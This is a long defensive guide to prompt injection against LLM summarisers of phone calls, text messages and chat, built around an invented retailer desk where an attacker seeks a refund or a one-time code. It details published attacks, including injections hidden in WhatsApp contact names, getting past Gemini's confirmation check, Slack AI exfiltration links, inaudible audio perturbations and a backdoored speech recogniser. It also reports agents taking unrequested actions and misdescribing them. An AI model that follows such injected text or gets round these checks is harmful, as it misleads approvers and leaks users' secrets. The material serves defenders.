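# Prompt injection through calls, text messages and chat into an LLM summariser, and how to limit what the model is shown

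## How an incoming message can instruct the model that summarises it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one small piece (a token) at a time. Many organisations, and the assistants on many phones, use such a model as a summariser, which reads incoming calls, text messages and chat and writes a short account of them. The account usually goes to an approver, the person (occasionally a second model) who reads it and then decides on a request. Sometimes it goes to an acting model, which chooses actions or calls tools such as a payment system.

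The arrangement spares the approver a long conversation, but it also lets anyone with the phone number put words in front of the model, which may include instructions. Prompt injection is text or sound that a model treats as an instruction even though it came from someone with no right to instruct it. With a summariser, it arrives inside the content the model is meant to summarise. Untrusted content is anything in the model's input that an outsider could have written, spoken or altered.

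The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where the user persuades a model to break its maker's rules, and complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection because they consider an embarrassing chatbot reply the vendor's problem. But the developer is responsible when a model misreports a stranger's message to the person who approves payments.

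### The account-change desk

In an invented example, customers text, chat with or call a retailer's account-change desk to change an address or phone number, or to ask for a refund. Before the desk changes anything, it sends a six-digit one-time code to the phone number on record and asks the customer to repeat it. A summariser then writes a note on the case, and an approver reads the note and accepts or refuses the request. The summariser's input includes the customer's record and the code, because the desk's software files everything about a case together. The code is a secret, a value that must not reach the attacker.

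The attacker in this example knows a customer's name and order number but does not have the customer's phone. The aim is either approval of a refund of 480 pounds, paid to the attacker's own card, or the code itself. Whatever the attacker sends goes through five stages:

1. Arrival. A text or chat line comes in, or a caller speaks and speech recognition (software that turns speech into text) writes the words down.
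2. The model's input. The desk's software joins its orders to the model, the customer's record, the code and the message into one text.
3. The summary. The model writes the note.
4. The reader. The approver, or an acting model, decides on the strength of the note.
5. The path back out. Something leaves the desk as a result: an automatic reply to the sender, a request to a web address in the note, a payment.

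The attacker touches only the arrival. From there the desk's own software carries the words onward, into the same input as the code.

### Why the model can take a message for an order

People tell an order from a document partly by where it comes from, such as a manager's voice or an envelope in the post. A language model receives everything "glued together", as Willison puts it, in one sequence of tokens with no separate channels, and it continues that sequence.

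Model makers try to restore the difference between instructions and data with role tags, which are markers that software, not the person typing, places around each segment. Separate tags mark the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, the model's reasoning, its replies, and outside material such as a web page, which is usually tagged "tool". Model makers then train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and to use tool material as information but never follow instructions in it. A careful developer would put the customer's text message under the tool tag.

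*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the tags determine which role the model internally assigns to text. The researchers wrapped neutral passages from the web in each of the five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading), which tag surrounded the text. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then applied it to real conversations. In four open models, text in the style of a user still scored 76 to 88% as user text after the researchers moved it inside the tool tag, and its "tool" score never passed 20%. When they removed every tag from one sample conversation, the passages of model reasoning scored 83% as reasoning, compared with 85% with the tags in place.

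Style, then, triggers the same internal signal as the tag, and has the stronger effect when the two disagree. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. In their plain-language account of the work, they compare it to guessing a stranger's profession from speech and dress when you could check an ID card.

Data theft was more common when the model confused a hidden command with the user's text. The same team gave an agent, meaning a model with tools, a web page to summarise and a file of secrets on the same machine. Each page hid the same command to upload the file, but the wording around it varied across 212 templates, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. Imitating the model's reasoning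 also worked. On most of the models tested, a plain hidden command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts, while the same command with forged reasoning beside it succeeded in 56 to 70%. In a parallel test with harmful chat requests, rewording the forged reasoning to remove its style but keep its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

This evidence is limited. The internal measurements cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, though apparently by treating anything that resembles it as suspect. The agent also read web pages rather than messages, and customer messages could well be harder. Little of an ordinary web page sounds like a user's request, whereas a text to an account-change desk nearly always is one. The summariser has to report that request without obeying it, and honest and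 hostile messages share the style that the classifier detects.

Engineers solved the database version of the problem with parameterised queries, which pass the words from a web form through a slot whose contents the database can never run as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no equivalent slot because it only predicts the next token. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", something with privileges that an outsider can steer it into using on the outsider's behalf. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, likewise holds that prevention is impossible in general, though blocking in specific cases is getting much better. A reader objected under the post that this may be true only of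 designs that feed everything through one undifferentiated stream. That seems fair, but it doesn't help a desk that runs on today's models.

### How often it works on current models

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, reports tests by Gray Swan, a company that collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions and ran them against models doing coding, tool use and on-screen computer work. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt achieved the attacker's goal 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest model from any other maker, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest. At a desk, the figure for repeated attempts matters more, because another text message costs the attacker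 almost nothing.

Such figures become outdated. Schneier's July post reported 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks in the reported results, though Anthropic had also changed the test conditions.

Results also depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan built a stronger attacking program and trained it on the 40 coding scenarios it would later face. It succeeded in 57% of attempts on Fable 5.1 without extra safeguards, and in 13% when Anthropic switched on a detector that inspects outside content before the model acts on it. Without the detector, every successful attack was on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's safety classifiers divert some requests. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic considers the test far easier for the attacker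 than real life, where the target is unknown and repeated attempts risk discovery. A desk that buys the safest model on the list may not always have that model reading its messages. Neither benchmark includes text messages or calls.

### A false summary and a stolen secret

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists possible aims of an attack: unauthorised use of tools, theft of protected data, manipulation of the model's reasoning or output, and overload. A summariser that only writes notes has no tools to misuse, and overloading it gets the attacker neither the refund nor the code. That leaves two harms for the desk. A false summary misstates the case and leads to a wrong decision. Exfiltration moves a secret to a place where the attacker can read it.

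To exploit a false summary, an attacker only has to get words into the input of a model whose output somebody relies on. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the application. No confidential data leaks, but the wrong person gets the interview. People have tried this on courts. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes lawyers in Brazil who put an instruction in a petition telling the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially. The system flagged and blocked it. In Connecticut, a claimant hid white text in court filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with the claimant. The court said it used no AI to review filings, but it still took away the claimant's electronic filing rights. Both attempts used documents and both failed, but they had the same aim as the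 attacker at the desk, which is to sway a decision through the model that reads for the person making it.

The nearest published parallel to the desk is a test that Reco, a security vendor, ran and reported itself, so it deserves some caution. The testers planted a false internal note in a customer-relations record that an agent running on Anthropic's Fable 5 would read. The agent's instructions were to treat record fields as data and never follow orders inside them. It still looked up the sales pipeline of an unrelated company, which nobody had asked for, and presented the lookup to the user as a helpful check.

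Exfiltration is harder for the attacker. Willison names three conditions that one system must meet: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. If any one is missing, the theft fails, even if the message has completely misled the model. Outward paths are easy to overlook. Willison includes requests to another company's software, image loading, and even links that the user might click, because the address of an image or link can contain stolen data.

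All three conditions were present in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that reads a user's mail and documents. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a shared Word document that carried instructions for the assistant. The user opened it and typed a greeting. The assistant searched the mailbox for an email with the subject "The Code", then showed a preview page that, without any click from the user, fetched a font from the attacker's server, with the email's contents written into the font's web address. Microsoft confirmed the fault in November 2025 and finished patching it in March 2026.

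Embrace The Red concludes that the outward path is the only condition anyone can realistically enforce. That is probably right for an office assistant, because its whole purpose is to read private mail. But the desk's summariser can write a good note without seeing the six digits, so its builders can act on two of the conditions.

The refund fits awkwardly into Willison's scheme because no secret needs to leak. Meta's rule for agents covers it by widening the last of the three conditions to changing state or communicating externally, and allows an agent to meet no more than two of them in one session. A payment changes state, and at the desk the approver makes that change based on a note that the attacker may have influenced.

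### Both attacks at the desk

To get the refund, the attacker texts the desk under the customer's name and asks for 480 pounds back on a recent order. The customer's record shows no return, and nobody has repeated the code. If the attacker merely lies, the note should say that the customer claims to have sent the goods back, and the approver will look for the parcel. So the message also contains a passage, written in the style of the desk's own instructions, saying that the identity check has succeeded and that the note should recommend payment. This passage sits a few lines from the real instructions in the model's input. A filter for suspected instructions might catch it. If it does not, and the model follows the passage, the note will replace "The customer says" with "identity confirmed, goods returned, refund due", in the same tone as every other note. The approver has no reason to doubt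 this unless the note shows which record each statement rests on. Structured fields, which accept only values such as yes or no, would keep out the attacker's wording, but a model under the attacker's influence can still enter the wrong value.

To get the code, the attacker first asks to change the phone number on the account, which makes the desk send six digits to the real customer's phone and file a copy with the case. The attacker then sends a second text with an instruction to include those digits in the note. Input redaction, the removal of sensitive values before the model reads the text, would prevent this because the model would have no digits to copy. Without it, the digits reach the summary, and the risk depends on where the summary is sent. If the desk's software texts every customer an acknowledgement that quotes the note's opening line, the attacker receives the code within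 seconds, repeats it to the desk, and passes the identity check. The records would show an ordinary check. The attacker then controls the account and can get a refund of 480 pounds without using injection to request it.

A web link in the note leaks the digits more slowly, because they are sent in the link's address only when the approver clicks it or the approver's screen automatically loads a preview. One-time codes expire, often within minutes, so a code may be useless by the time a note has waited an hour in a queue, but an account number or access key would still work. Output redaction, applied to the note before anyone receives it, and a destination allow-list, a fixed list of the only places data may be sent, both act at this point. If there is no acknowledgement and the note has no live links, staff can still read the six digits on the approver's screen without the attacker receiving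 them.

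## Finding the ways in: text messages, chat and notifications

At the account-change desk, the attacker controls only the incoming message. Anyone who builds or checks a summariser therefore starts by listing everything in that message that an outsider can set. The list begins with the text, but the software between the phone network and the model usually passes on other data too, and several published attacks were carried in that other data.

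### What a sender controls besides the words

The sender of a contact card can put any text in its name field. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes tests on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and instruct through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. The testers made a WhatsApp contact whose name continued into an instruction to download and run a script. In their scenario, the victim forwards the contact to the agent with an innocent question and sees nothing odd, because the phone shows only the start of a long name. OpenClaw copied the whole name into the model's input between two marker characters. WhatsApp allows those characters inside a name, so the model could not tell where the name ended, and the agent ran the script. The attack also worked through the name field of a vCard (a standard file for contact details)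 and the label on a shared location.

An instruction hidden in a picture failed on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imperva guesses that model makers have trained against this trick because researchers have reported it so often. The testers do not say how many attempts they made, so the result shows that the card attack can work but not how often. OpenClaw's developers have since moved names and labels into a separate block marked as untrusted, but Imperva saw other assistants handling them much as OpenClaw had before. At the desk, the attacker would not need a victim to forward the card.

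Names also cause trouble when software uses them to decide whom to trust. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 advisories (notices of security flaws) about OpenClaw. In thirteen of them, the software checked senders against its list of approved people using a name the sender could change. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, any user who took the display name "alice" could pass as the approved Alice. The numeric ID behind each Telegram account never changes, but the list accepted usernames, which a stranger can claim once their owner gives them up. Username matching was an intended feature, and OpenClaw's automated tests checked that it worked. The developers fixed both flaws by removing the comparison by name.

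Ten more of the advisories concerned how messages are delivered. Companies such as Twilio and Telnyx receive texts for a business and forward each one to a web address used by the business's software, with a cryptographic signature that proves where it came from. OpenClaw accepted some of these deliveries without checking the signature, so someone who found the address could have submitted a forged text.

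Besides filling in a message's fields, the sender chooses the language, timing and number of messages. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* points out that the assistant understands almost any language, so an attacker can write an instruction in one the victim doesn't read. Sending many items can push some out of sight. When a user asked Google's Gemini for the day's meetings, it displayed the first five and put the rest behind a "Show more" button, but the model read them all. Timing matters most at the desk, where the attacker can text just after the software has filed a new code with the case.

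### Open channels: the attack on Gemini's notifications

Anyone who knows a phone number can text it without the owner's approval, but only people with an account can post in a workspace chat such as Slack. More people can therefore attempt an injection by text, and they risk less if they fail, because an employer can dismiss a member of its workspace but can do very little about a stranger with a prepaid phone.

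A phone's notifications put all these channels in one place. On Android, Gemini's Utilities component can read notifications aloud and reply to them, as Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* explains. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (3 June 2026) describes how the security researcher Or Yair attacked Gemini's voice assistant through Utilities without installing anything on the victim's phone. The notification-reading tool passed the text of each notification to the model, which could take that text for an instruction. Because the tool reads notifications from any app, the attack worked equally well through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and plain SMS. Yair calls the number of ways in "effectively infinite".

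The simplest result was a false summary. A message from the attacker made Gemini announce a fake WhatsApp message from the victim's manager, asking for documents to be put in a particular online folder. People tend to have notifications read to them when they can't look at the phone, for instance while driving, so they hear a familiar name in the assistant's voice and can't check it against the screen.

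Yair then did the same without knowing any of the victim's contacts. The model reads the waiting notifications together, so the injected text could tell it to take the first real sender's name in the queue and attach the false message to that person. In any summariser that reads messages in batches, one outsider's text can change what the summary attributes to other people.

Getting Gemini to act was harder, because Google had added a check on sensitive actions. Yair tested the check from outside and inferred that it compared the user's latest reply with the assistant's latest words, to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. He got past it by making the user's "yes" to one question count as consent to another. Gemini then opened connected windows, switched on lights and a boiler, opened web addresses that reveal a phone's rough location, and put the phone into a live Zoom call. It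 also saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory, which follows the account to other devices, and set up a daily task to read out the user's recent messages.

SafeBreach backs these claims with recorded demonstrations but gives no success rates. In the Zoom demonstration, Yair had set the test phone to fetch a trusted site's address from a local server, so for that part a real attacker would need to control a site that Google already considers safe. By his account, almost any harmless site earns that rating after a while, so this requirement is not hard to meet.

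Yair reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a model that screens incoming text for suspected instructions, had stopped it. Google made the fix on its servers, so users had nothing to install. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the route existed only on Android and that there is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

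### What the calendar fixes covered

Google had already dealt with a very similar attack that year. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, put instructions in the titles of Google Calendar invitations and sent them to their own accounts. When the user asked Gemini about the week's events, the model read the instructions too. In many of the demonstrations, the instructions took effect only after the user typed something ordinary such as "thanks". The researchers list 14 attack scenarios, including deleting events, opening windows, starting a video call and sending the titles of six meetings to an outside website. They also planted instructions in email subjects and shared documents.

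Google lets users choose whether their calendar shows invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have replied. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people never change the default. They note that a stricter setting doesn't stop someone the victim knows, such as a colleague or a former partner.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair reported all this to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's full statement, on the study's website, lists the repairs: more requests for user confirmation before sensitive operations, better detection of suspicious links, and a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google tested the repairs by rerunning the original prompts with numerous variations.

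Yair's work on notifications shows that those repairs protected the new channel only in part. He first reused the delayed command from the calendar study, and Gemini refused it every time. The check on actions therefore still worked, at least until he found a way to satisfy it. The screening of incoming text was less effective. An instruction in nearly the same format as the calendar one still reached the model and changed what it told the user. An outside tester cannot tell whether Google screened notifications less strictly than invitations or its classifier checked the text and failed to flag it.

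A filter on incoming text has to cover each channel separately, and an attacker can move on to one that isn't filtered yet. A check on the assistant's actions covers every channel, including those nobody thought to list. But it doesn't stop an attack that only needs the assistant to give someone false information. In the desk's refund attack, for example, the summariser takes no action and the approver pays the refund.

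The episode also shows how quickly an estimate of safety can become outdated. Nassi and colleagues had scored a set of five defences and concluded that an attacker would need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of specialised processors and several months to beat them. Google sent the researchers its statement about the repairs on 26 June 2025, and 52 days later Yair reported a way round them that he had found by trial and error. His result doesn't refute the estimate, because Google's measures only partly overlapped with the five defences.

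Kaspersky suggests that users turn off message previews, so that a notification announces a new message without quoting it. The assistant then has no outsider's text to read, whichever app the message came through. But it also can't summarise the message, and many people switched the feature on for those summaries.

### Channels limited to members

*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, describes the best-known attack on a workspace chat. Slack AI answered questions by searching the messages that the person asking was entitled to read, including those in every public channel in the workspace, even channels the person had not joined. The attacker, who needed an ordinary account, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When a colleague asked Slack AI for an access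 key they had stored in a private channel, the search put the private message and the attacker's message into the same input.

The model followed the attacker's message. Instead of the key, the colleague saw an error notice and a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker. Slack AI was supposed to cite its sources, but the answer cited only the private channel. In a second test, where the attacker's message produced a phishing link, the answer did cite the attacker's channel. Because the citations sometimes omit the hostile source, they give a reader little help.

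PromptArmor reported the attack to Slack on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, and that all members can see messages in public channels, which is "intended behavior". This was true, but PromptArmor's complaint was that the model followed instructions in such messages. PromptArmor went public on 20 August and Slack issued a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack needed an existing account in the same workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

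Slack has since added several protections to its AI features. An undated Slack guide lists safety instructions to the model, safeguards in how the software assembles the model's input, link filtering, checks on the output's format, and content filters. The default filter setting aims to block prompt attacks. Administrators can turn the content filters off, but the other measures stay in place. The guide gives no figures for how often these measures stop an injection. The rule on which messages the AI features can use looks much the same as in 2024. Slack says the features use the data that a member can access at the time of the request, so a message in a public channel that only the sender has joined can presumably still reach the model.

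Membership offers less protection than it seems to, because members bring in material from outside. On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began to read uploaded files. A document that an employee downloads and then uploads to Slack could carry an instruction from someone with no account. PromptArmor thought this would probably work but had not tested it.

Group membership is also weak protection when software gives every member the owner's authority. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A group member whom the owner had never approved mentioned the agent and gave it one of five harmful orders, such as transferring cryptocurrency or emailing out a summary of the owner's inbox. All 15 combinations of platform and order succeeded on all five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.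 The attack also worked from an account that could not message the agent privately. Orders sent by email, tested in 50 cases per model, succeeded 2% to 20% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the difference to the role tags. OpenClaw placed group messages in the model's input as the user's words, and placed the content of emails as tool output. The models followed the group messages much as their makers had trained them to follow a user. The 75 successes therefore look more like repeated instances of one fault than independent findings. The comparison with email is also imperfect, because the group messages stated the order outright while the emails disguised it in ten different ways. The models predate the current generation, but a better model would not obviously help when the software labels a stranger's words as the user's.

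The buyer of a summariser can therefore ask the supplier which tag it puts customers' messages under in the model's input. The right answer is the tool tag, but role confusion means that using it is not enough.

### Summaries inside the notification

Some phones now summarise messages automatically. According to Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications*, a model on Pixel phones condenses unread messages from Google Messages, WhatsApp and other popular apps, and the user can tap the notification to see the full thread. Short messages may not be summarised, so a sender who wants theirs summarised has a reason to write a long one.

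The nearest published test is an experiment, described by 9to5Mac, on the model that runs on Apple devices. Each trial took a random task, such as converting text to American spelling, and added a Wikipedia paragraph containing a hidden attack that tried to make the model produce an offensive sentence. The researchers called the model directly, so their trials measure it without whatever the notification software adds or strips out. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* reports that Apple has apparently fixed the weaknesses already.

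The security of customers' phones matters to the desk because it texts the six-digit codes to them. An assistant that reads notifications could take in the desk's code and an attacker's message together, unless the phone's operating system masks such codes first. The attacker could then try to get the code while sending the desk only the request that triggers it. None of these tests tried that combination.

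### The list for the account-change desk

Suppose the desk has two open channels, a phone number for texts and a chat window on the retailer's website that anyone can use without an account. If staff also discuss cases in a workspace chat that the summariser reads, the workspace needs its own list of ways in, including the files staff upload.

For each row of the list, the builders can ask whether the note needs that item. The desk already holds the customer's name and phone number, so the summariser doesn't need the sender's version of either. A refund request rarely calls for a contact card or a location. The message body has to stay because it is the text being summarised, though a plain text message can't contain white-on-white text as an email can.

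| What the attacker sets | By text message | By website chat | What it offers the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Free text, as long as several joined messages | Free text, including pasted passages in the style of the desk's own instructions | A false account of the refund, or an order to copy the code into the note |
| Name and sender number | Any signature, and on some services a forged number | Anything that fits in the name box | The standing of the real customer, or a second place to hide an instruction |
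| Order number | The real one, which the attacker knows | The real one | A place in the customer's case, beside the record and the code |
| Pictures, contact cards, locations | All of them, if the desk's number accepts them | Files, with file names of the attacker's choice, if the window accepts uploads | Words that reach the model but not the approver's screen |
| Links | A web address | A web address, possibly under different visible words | A page for the approver to open |
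| Language | Any | Any | An instruction that the model can follow and the approver cannot read |
| Timing | Straight after the desk sends a code | While the chat is open and the code is on file | The attacker's words and the code in the same input |
| Number of messages | Repeats at almost no cost, from several phones | Several windows at once | More attempts, and a thread too long for the approver to read |
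| Delivery to the desk's software | A fake "text" sent straight to the web address, if the software skips the signature check | A fake chat line, if the chat service has the same gap | Messages with no phone or browser behind them |

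## Finding the ways in: phone calls, voicemail and recordings

A text message reaches the summariser as the words the attacker typed, but a phone call arrives as sound, which the desk's software must convert into a form a language model can process. Builders do this in one of two ways, and each exposes the model to different attacks.

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs for voice agents, the programs that answer calls and talk back. One chains a speech recognition model, a text model, and a speech synthesiser for the replies. The other centres on a single model that takes in and produces sound. A summariser needs only the part of either design that takes in speech.

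### The two designs, step by step

In the transcript design, the phone system records the call and speech recognition software transcribes it. Other software works out who spoke when and labels each turn. The desk's software adds the labelled text to the rest of the case and passes it all to a text model, which writes the note.

In the direct-audio design, the desk's software sends the recording to an audio-language model, which accepts both sound and text. One part of the model turns the sound into tokens or other numbers. The rest processes these in one sequence with the written instructions and writes the note without first producing a transcript.

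Meyer and colleagues point out that a chain is often easier to control and to repair part by part. They add that a single model can reply faster and keep acoustic information that text loses. A summariser that writes its note after the call gains little from faster replies.

A caller can speak an instruction to the model whether it receives the audio directly or reads a transcript. If it receives the audio, the caller can also include a signal that people don't hear as speech. With a transcript, that signal must first fool the speech recogniser. This is possible, and *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of work on making recognisers write down words the attacker chose. But those words then appear in the transcript, where someone can find them.

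### What a spoken sentence becomes in a transcript

*OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting-summary software, includes a typical prompt with a sentence that sets the task, some context, the word "TRANSCRIPT" and then the transcript. A companion prompt for extracting tasks puts its final instruction straight after the transcript with no marker between them, so the last sentence spoken in the meeting comes right before that instruction. If the account-change desk used this layout, a caller who spoke last could supply that sentence.

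The speech recogniser adds the punctuation, so a caller can't easily produce brackets, line breaks or imitation role tags. That rules out tricks like the WhatsApp contact name that contained OpenClaw's own marker characters. It probably doesn't rule out much else, because Ye and colleagues found that style alone can make a model treat text as a user's request.

Speaker labels are guesses made by software. The systems in *OSynth* compare a sample of each voice with samples that workspace members have stored, and return the matching name. A phone desk can avoid this guesswork by recording staff and caller on separate tracks. If both share one track, a caller who plays a recording or clone of a staff member's voice might get a sentence labelled as the desk's own. A caller could also say the label aloud, since it is only a word in the model's input. Both attacks are untested possibilities.

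An attacker can get a false name into a summary just by saying it on the call. *Beyond Transcripts* (2026), a study of summaries of recorded conversations, includes a prompt that tells the model to call the speakers Person A and Person B and to add their names if the call provides them. That is harmless for a chat between friends, but if an attacker calls the desk and gives the customer's name, the note would give it as the speaker's name. The prompt also restricts the summary to information that the transcript supports, but the transcript would support the false name because the attacker said it.

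A speech recogniser may mangle a web address or a long account number, which makes a working link harder to plant by voice than by text, but it may also drop a "not" and reverse what the caller said. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, list transcription errors among the things that can steer a summary, but their main concern is deliberate phrasing. They expect people in meetings to use stock phrases such as "key takeaway", to repeat their point, and to speak early or when the topic changes, because summarising models tend to favour such material. They base this on earlier research into summarisation and did not test any notetaker. If they are right, a caller who says twice that the main issue is an unpaid refund can influence the note without giving an order, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss it.

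### A tampered speech recogniser

A speech recogniser that has been tampered with can also add false text to a transcript. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers at Imperial College London altered speech recognition models to transcribe most people normally but add a bank-transfer request when one chosen person spoke. They passed each transcript to an agent as the user's message. According to Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (2026), the altered version of Whisper-medium, an open model, added the request more than nine times out of ten when the actor Judi Dench spoke. Given those transcripts, an agent running on Claude Haiku made the transfer in a simulated bank about half the time, and one running on Claude Opus did so about four times in five.

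A subtler version added or dropped a "not" in what the target said, and succeeded about a third of the time. This attack is worse for a summariser because the transcript reads normally, so the approver has no reason to play the recording.

A caller can't do this over the phone, because the attacker needs access to the recogniser while someone is fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular use). Dench's voice was also the easiest of the five tested, and ordinary retraining on clean speech almost removed the behaviour from Whisper. The desk should still ask who trained its recogniser. The choice of role tag matters for transcripts too, because the agents here received them as the user's words.

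### How often spoken instructions work

Published measurements of spoken instructions against call or meeting summarisers are scarce. The nearest tests are of agents that hold the conversation themselves. Meyer and colleagues, who work for the testing company Veris AI, used simulated callers to test eleven voice agents on a fictional bank's card line. Each agent handled every scenario three times. In the one scenario with a spoken prompt injection, the agents resisted in all 32 calls that could be graded, and one call could not be. They did slightly worse, passing 29 of 33 calls, when the caller claimed to have already been verified, which is close to the refund trick at the desk.

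The agents were much worse at withholding information. When a caller probed to find out which identity detail was wrong, only 13 of 33 calls passed, because agents that refused the request often still revealed which detail it was. Neither design was clearly safer. Across all the hostile scenarios, the seven chained agents completed 48% to 81% of calls correctly, and the four direct-audio agents 70% to 84%.

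These results are only limited evidence of how a summariser would behave. An agent can refuse a caller, but a summariser has to write something, and it should report that the caller tried to give it orders. The test calls also had better sound quality than most phone lines, and only one scenario tested a spoken injection.

*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested voice agents with an automated attacker that adapted to each reply, running 50 conversations per model for each type of attack. When the agents could read customer records directly, attackers got past the identity check in 9% to 18% of attempts and obtained private data in 14% to 28%, depending on the model. When the agents could only send queries and receive results, both rates fell to zero on all seven models. With only 50 attempts each, the true rates could still be a few per cent, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5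 Pro, are now old. But the result supports keeping the code out of the desk's model altogether.

Restricting access did not stop what Li and colleagues call data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false instructions in the conversation history or the records and the agent later treats them as valid. These attacks still worked in 7% to 15% of attempts, and they worked more often than before on five of the seven models. A desk that keeps recordings and summarises them again later has the same problem, because a sentence from one call can influence the note on the next.

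### AudioHijack: instructions hidden in the sound

The strongest evidence on direct audio comes from *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), which describes an attack called AudioHijack. The attacker alters a recording before someone asks an assistant to work with it, for example to transcribe a meeting. The injection is in the sound itself, unlike SafeBreach's attack on Gemini's voice assistant, which used written notifications. The attacker cannot see or change the user's request, just as a caller cannot see the desk's instructions to its summariser.

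A model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate how a tiny change anywhere in the sound would raise or lower the probability of a chosen sentence. Software repeats this calculation thousands of times, adjusting the sound slightly each time, until the model writes that sentence when given the clip. If the sentence is an order or the start of a tool call, the model tends to continue and act on it as though the user had asked.

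An audio clip tuned to one user request often fails with another. Chen and colleagues found that when a clip failed, most of the model's attention (the weighting that sets how much each earlier token counts) went to the user's request. They therefore tuned each clip against 100 different requests and added a term to the calculation that shifted attention towards the audio. They also made the changes to the audio resemble room echo so that people would be less likely to notice them.

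They tested 13 open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on requests that the clips had not met in preparation, and counted six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to hear nothing
- refusing a harmless request
- stating false information
- passing on a phishing link
- taking on another persona
- misusing tools

Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, but with SpeechGPT the misbehaviour appeared in only 15% to 42% of trials. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's small vocabulary of 1,000 sound tokens, which leaves the attacker few ways to vary the input.

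Several of these misbehaviours would do harm even if the summariser has no tools. A voicemail that makes the model report an empty recording hides a complaint from the approver, and a false statement in the note could get the refund paid. A phishing link would reach a member of staff inside a note from the desk's own software.

The tool tests used three models that could search the web, download files, read a calendar and send email. In the longest attack, the sound made the model list the user's appointments and email them to the attacker. This attack succeeded 95% of the time on one model and 83% on another, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often stopped for the user's confirmation.

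Chen and colleagues then sent clips to three commercial voice agents, one on Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. The agents carried out unauthorised tool actions in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. The team prepared the clips for the first two agents on open versions of the same models. The third, a larger Mistral agent, shares only its audio component with the open model, and the phishing attack worked on it only 14% of the time. The team chose clips that had already succeeded on the open models, so a first attempt would succeed less often.

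The attack is limited mainly by its need for access to the model's weights. It transfers poorly between unrelated models, and a desk whose supplier uses a closed model with no published relative is not exposed to the form Chen and colleagues tested. Microsoft's reply, quoted in Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos Can Hijack Your AI Voice Chatbot*, was that the study tested the model directly, whereas real applications can add further layers of protection. That is true, but it leaves the protection to whoever builds the application.

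Other sounds can also work against closed models. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested 11 audio-capable agents with injections that play at the same time as other speech. One method, "dialect", succeeded in 56% of attempts on average and in 70.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. Google does not publish that model's weights, so nobody outside the company could have tuned the sound against it directly.

Attacks hidden in audio succeed less often in longer recordings, but they can still work. Chen and colleagues hid a 15-second altered passage in longer clips and played them to Gemma-3n, the smallest model they tested. The attack worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% in a ten-minute one. Doubling the passage to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute figure to 89%. A full call recording is therefore somewhat harder to attack than a short voicemail, but an attacker who knows the usual length of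 a call can allow for it.

### Whether altered sound survives a phone line

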